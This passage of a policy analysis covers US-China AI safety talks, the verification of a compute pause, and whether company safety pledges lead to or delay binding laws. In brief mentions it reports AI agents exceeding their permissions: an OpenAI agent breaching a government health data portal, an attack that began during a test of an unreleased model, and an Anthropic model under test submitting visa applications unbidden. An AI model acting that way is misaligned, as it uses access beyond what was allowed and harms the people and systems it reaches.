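Gan's model leaves out the risk that inspections expose military or commercial secrets. If inspectors passed on the leader's methods, the follower would catch up faster and the agreement would fail sooner. On the other hand, Gan assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, even if temporary. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start still does not finish first, because the leader restarts on schedule and passes it. If only finishing first matters, the leader could tolerate more uncertainty than the dates in the table suggest.

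### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. diena.lt's *Bessentas* reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He also said that Washington did not want to hold back innovation and that it would spread American practices and values to the rest of the world.

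In September, the two countries set up the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to create a separate channel for AI incidents, but did not say when it would start or what information they would share.

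Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected them to focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

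Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, but that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Testing methods could eventually supply a common standard for a treaty. But a test of hacking skill may also reveal what the tester's own models can do. Research on nuclear safety cooperation described by Hatz found that countries need a high degree of trust before they share complex safety technology, because sharing it risks exposing sensitive information.

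Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had reached an understanding on human control of military decisions, though no written statement from the talks included it. He said neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said both countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, as volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

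Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not said whether an officer must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Even with a clear rule, an inspector could not easily tell whether an officer had considered each recommendation or simply approved them all. The understanding may help to set expectations, but it would be among the hardest AI rules to verify.

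Trump's public statements about regulation that week were inconsistent. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he opposed rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". One way to reconcile them is that Trump might accept a limited bargain with Xi but not an international agency that could restrict American companies.

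At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In a joint statement with the Netherlands, China also backed international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. But safety coordination and military rules would not require China to slow its AI development. Baker and colleagues report that Beijing had earlier retreated from stricter safety proposals, amid arguments that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

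By early December the US and Chinese militaries were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had announced in September. Such a memorandum requires much less of either side than a limit on AI would. Progress was slow because US officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Military officials had held two rounds of lower-level talks in November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami.

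### Why the rivals might refuse

American leaders believe they are ahead and that the lead will be decisive. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins", and in September he claimed a lead of at least a year. He also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent told an audience in June that the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By November he was arguing that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A government that thinks this way sees a pause as giving up both its chance to win and its best defence.

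The size of the lead could support the opposite conclusion. In Gan's model, a country that is further ahead can pause for longer before its rival catches up. If Trump's estimate is right, the United States could show more restraint than the leader in Gan's example, which is only six months ahead. But this argument will not persuade a president whose goal is the lead itself.

China also has reasons to refuse. A pause at current levels would preserve the American advantage, much as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would in 1946. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. China could reasonably suspect that an American proposal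 for inspectors to count its chips was another way to hold it back.

Hatz describes researchers who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. The United States and China do not share one. Inspectors under an AI treaty might also learn about military projects, the problem Coe and Vaynman identify in older arms control.

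### Why they might sign

The two governments could sign something narrower than a pause. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test frontier models for their ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing them widely. Both countries could keep competing on AI under that rule. Each would benefit if the other followed it, because a terrorist could use a Chinese or an American model against either of them. This fits Bessent's concern about non-state actors and his plan to exchange testing methods.

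China could also agree to inspections in exchange for more American chips. Washington restricts chip exports partly because it cannot see how China uses the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable verification could let the United States replace broad bans with checks on particular uses, so American companies could sell more chips. The United States would also learn more about Chinese AI. Former US officials quoted in Chow's (2026) *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* say that even talks on AI safety give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses.

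But such a trade may be losing value. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, while they tried to develop their own. He thought they were many years behind. If they catch up, Washington will have less to offer in return for inspections, and inspectors will have to track a supply chain that lies largely inside China.

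A crisis could change what both governments want. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Baker and colleagues think that a terrorist attack carried out with AI, a narrow escape or very clear experimental evidence could lead to similar cooperation. The Hugging Face attack has so far produced only talks and a promised communication channel. After a more serious incident, governments might want a treaty before anyone had built the equipment to verify it.

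Evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that the two governments are more likely to refuse than to sign any agreement that limits AI development. Neither has publicly proposed one to the other, and the US administration rejects the idea of slowing down. An agreement on incident reports or pre-release tests is more plausible, because it would let both countries keep competing. McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved about as much as the current relationship allows. If so, even these modest agreements could take years.

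### What a joint trial could settle

The two countries could test verification without first agreeing on a treaty. Each could open one data centre, with older chips and no secret models, to the other's inspectors. The host would run ordinary work there for 30 weeks and secretly add a forbidden training run in ten of them, chosen at random. At the end of each week, the inspectors would report whether they thought the host had cheated.

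If the inspectors caught seven of the ten violations, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 35% and 93%. The bottom of that range is just above the one third needed in the earlier calculation, so even a small trial could show whether inspections might deter a cautious government. The inspectors' reports on the other 20 weeks would give a first estimate of false alarms. Each host could also plant a harmless secret, such as a made-up design document, and check afterwards whether the inspectors had learned it.

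This trial would not show whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. To test that, the countries could agree on a sample of several thousand chips, record their serial numbers at the factory and let the owners move some without notice. Inspectors would then try to account for every chip.

The United States could first try the equipment with an ally such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute has technical staff and experience of confidential testing. A successful trial would make the equipment more credible, but it would be weak evidence that rivals could use it. If China or the United States refused to open even an outdated site, that would be some evidence that it would not accept inspections, though it might refuse because of an unrelated dispute. If both agreed and the inspections worked, the remaining question would be whether they wanted a limit.

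## Whether pledges and tests lead to binding rules or delay them

The United States and China are unlikely to agree on a limit soon, so any binding rules on frontier AI in the next few years will probably come from national or state law. Many supporters of pledges and tests see them as a step toward such laws. Companies try out safety frameworks and audits, lawmakers see which ones work, and a statute then makes those compulsory. Critics expect pledges and tests to delay legislation, because a pledge lets politicians claim that they have dealt with the problem. They also expect any law that does pass to copy a standard that companies wrote for themselves.

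Others want legislators to act first and use frameworks and tests as tools of the law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says Congress should match the strongest protections states have adopted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

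Writing the law first has its own difficulties. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill as written might not have applied to it.

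### How a pledge can help or block a law

In a hypothetical example, legislators value the harm from unregulated AI at 100. A law would reduce the harm to 40, and they value the burden of the political fights needed to pass it at 50. They pass the law because the 60 it removes in harm is more than the burden. If companies first promise precautions that reduce the harm to 80, the law would remove only 40 more. That is less than 50, so legislators drop the law, and the public is left with twice as much harm as it would have faced under it.

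But a pledge can also make a law easier to pass, because companies that already take the precautions have less reason to fight it. If political opposition falls from 50 to 30, the law passes after all. The pledge helps the law only if it weakens opposition enough to make up for the reduced need. An empty pledge does the most damage, because legislators may believe that the harm has fallen when it hasn't.

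### From restraint to rule in biology and arms control

The scientists who called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the work, to write guidelines. NIH issued them 23 months later, in June 1976. The guidelines followed the approach agreed at the Asilomar conference, and researchers who ignored them could lose their federal grants.

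The guidelines did not bind companies that worked without federal money. Cambridge, Massachusetts, applied them to every laboratory within its limits in 1977. Congress considered several bills to do the same nationally, which many scientists lobbied against, and passed none. Asilomar is therefore evidence that voluntary measures can both lead to binding rules and delay them. A voluntary practice became a condition of funding within two years, but the existence of guidelines made a statute seem less necessary. The lack of a statute did little visible harm because the experiments proved safer than scientists had feared, but AI developers cannot count on the same being true of their work.

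The nuclear test moratorium collapsed before a treaty replaced part of it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they had no signed agreement and no inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. In March 1962 President Kennedy promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

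The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It permits underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The binding rule was narrower than the pledged moratorium, which had covered all tests, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The moratorium gave negotiators almost three years to work, but the Cuban Missile Crisis, less than a year before the treaty, probably did more to bring it about.

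President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 led fairly quickly to the Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on these weapons, but Nixon removed an important obstacle to it. He may also have weakened the treaty. Because the United States had already given up its weapons unconditionally, it had less to offer in exchange for inspections. The convention does not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union later violated it.

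All three cases ended in a rule, so they are a biased sample. Internet privacy had a different outcome. American websites began publishing privacy policies in the 1990s, and federal officials took action against companies that broke them, but Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law. California and other states passed their own laws instead. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes a similar pattern in AI, in which the federal government debates while states pass laws that Congress may eventually borrow from.

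### How company frameworks became law

The history of safety frameworks fits the stepping-stone argument well. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, companies at the Seoul summit promised in May 2024 to write their own, and the European Union included them in its code of practice in July 2025. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which makes them compulsory for large developers. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and other companies already followed.

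Lawmakers had started work on binding rules before the Seoul summit. EU negotiators agreed in December 2023 that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would have to assess and reduce serious risks. In February 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols and yearly outside audits, and let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the protocols but left out the compulsory audits.

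Company practice therefore seems to have affected which law could pass more than whether anyone proposed one. Critics can fairly reply that the law kept the parts companies had already accepted and dropped a part they resisted. New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

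| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Framework | The code requires one; a company outside the code must show equivalent compliance | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Testing | Compulsory, including adversarial tests | Describe the methods and publish a summary of the results | Describe how the company will test for catastrophic risk |
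| Outside checks | The code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose what part outsiders played | No general duty to hire an auditor |
| Fastest incident deadline | Two days | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the EU code's two-day limit applies to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and California's 24-hour limit applies to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois goes further than the other two states on audits. Its SB 315 makes safety audits compulsory, and California has since created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

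The laws also differ on the hardest promise made in Seoul, to stop if a model's risks are too high. Companies that sign the EU code agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and EU officials can challenge their reasoning. SB 53 legally requires a large developer to carry out any pause its framework promises, but a developer that promises only to "consider" pausing has no duty to pause. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and explains why. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat, and the publication requirement at least addresses that problem.

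Binding rules may cover companies that ignored their pledges. Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it signed the EU code. Under the code, it must give EU officials a framework for any model that the AI Act classes as a systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the Act.

Fines vary so much that "binding" means different things in different places. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a model and cost its developer $300 million. A single $1 million fine in California would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if it were certain to pay. In Europe, a developer with worldwide revenue of $40 billion could face a fine of $1.2 billion, so keeping the promise would cost less on average than breaking it if the chance of paying the full fine were above 25%.

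### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants to replace state laws on AI development with a lighter national standard. Its March 2026 plan for Congress says that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Congress had already rejected a broader proposal in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

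The administration has also tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the president's December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. It also reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state AI laws where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC lacks this power. Zhang and colleagues also write that overriding the California and New York laws would generally take an act of Congress.

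Federal pressure may still weaken state laws without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had decided those cases, Colorado replaced the act with a law that mainly requires notices. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado might have replaced the act even without the lawsuits.

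A bargain in Congress could produce stronger rules than the states have. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks, hire licensed auditors every six months, and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day. The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia objected to the freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

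In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would still have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

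Companies would prefer one standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the December panel that differing definitions and duties in 50 states would be hardest on small businesses. This argument is weaker for frontier rules, which apply to a few very large developers, than for rules on everyday AI products.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would normally need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoed it and everyone voted, they would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory frameworks but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

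### When a broken promise becomes deception

The FTC can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise without a new law. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the commission's usual test is whether a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertises outside audits and then skips them might fail that test, though having no audits is not deceptive if the company never mentioned them.

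Precise promises are the easiest to enforce. Anyone with the records could check whether the Accord's signatories hired outside auditors by their December deadline, but the signatories only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting, so a company that held none could say it had tried. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, is harder to accuse of deception than one that quietly breaks it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which may be difficult if the promise concerned the security of an unreleased model.

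Most cases end in a settlement called a consent order, which often lasts 20 years. The company agrees not to repeat the deception and, in many data-security cases, to set up a security programme and have outsiders assess it regularly. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but breaking the order can be very expensive. In 2011 Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An FTC case can turn a loose pledge into detailed legal duties, but only for one company and usually after something has gone wrong.

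The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). On 14 October it ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). With the marketing material, investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

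On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands. The FTC is still gathering evidence and may never bring a case. Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. A group of state attorneys general has already sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

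### What the administration might turn into law

The Accord states that it "may make sense" to codify its steps over time, but it commits nobody to a date or a bill. On the day the companies signed it, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration is asking Congress to limit state laws, so it has an obvious use for a voluntary alternative, as the delay argument predicts.

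It has been less consistent since then. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that companies must report and repair such incidents. The force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later, three federal agencies published practices for handling such incidents, but these were voluntary.

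Jay Clayton, who heads the force, then said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that it was considering mandatory incident reporting and building on the companies' commitments under the Accord. This is some evidence that a pledge can lead to rules even under a government that dislikes regulation. However, the visa incident better explains the timing, and an obligation without a statute or a penalty is only slightly firmer than a pledge. Incident reports also cost companies less than audits or limits on training, so a reporting rule would be weak evidence that the administration is willing to require those.

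Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies called for tighter rules on 30 November and cited their companies' own pauses. This fits the stepping-stone argument, since companies that have already held back want their rivals to do the same. It also fits the suspicion that leading companies prefer rules they already meet. Their response to a specific bill will be more informative than a general appeal.

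### What the next two years would have to show

The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. If they include a law requiring outside audits against a common standard, the Accord will look more like a step toward binding rules. If they cite the Accord as a reason to leave companies alone or override state laws, the critics will have strong evidence that it delays such rules.

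The content of any federal law passed by the end of 2028 would matter as much as its existence. Researchers could compare the final text with what each major developer was already doing when the bill appeared. A law that required only what all the signatories already did would support the view that companies had written the standard, although it could still improve the conduct of non-signatories. If the law required more and kept the audit methods that companies had tried under the Accord, the pledge would deserve some credit.

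Another test would be to compare the six signatories' lobbying on audits before and after September 2026 with that of Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord. Eight companies are too few for firm conclusions, but if the signatories became more willing than the other two to accept compulsory audits, that would suggest that the pledge had reduced opposition. If the signatories told Congress that the Accord made compulsory audits unnecessary, they would be using the pledge to resist binding rules, as its critics expect.

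People who want law to come first need evidence that statutes change conduct where pledges did not. It would help their case if Mistral, or another company that missed its Seoul promise, adopted a serious framework once officials could fine it. A large fine in Europe or California for violating a framework would be further evidence, especially if other developers then tightened their practices. If they instead made their frameworks vaguer, that would suggest that the law itself should set the minimum content of a framework.

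A serious accident could make it harder to tell whether pledges and tests had led to binding rules or delayed them, because Congress might pass within weeks laws it had refused for years. Bill drafts and committee records would then show whether legislators had taken their definitions, tests and audit rules from company practice or written their own.
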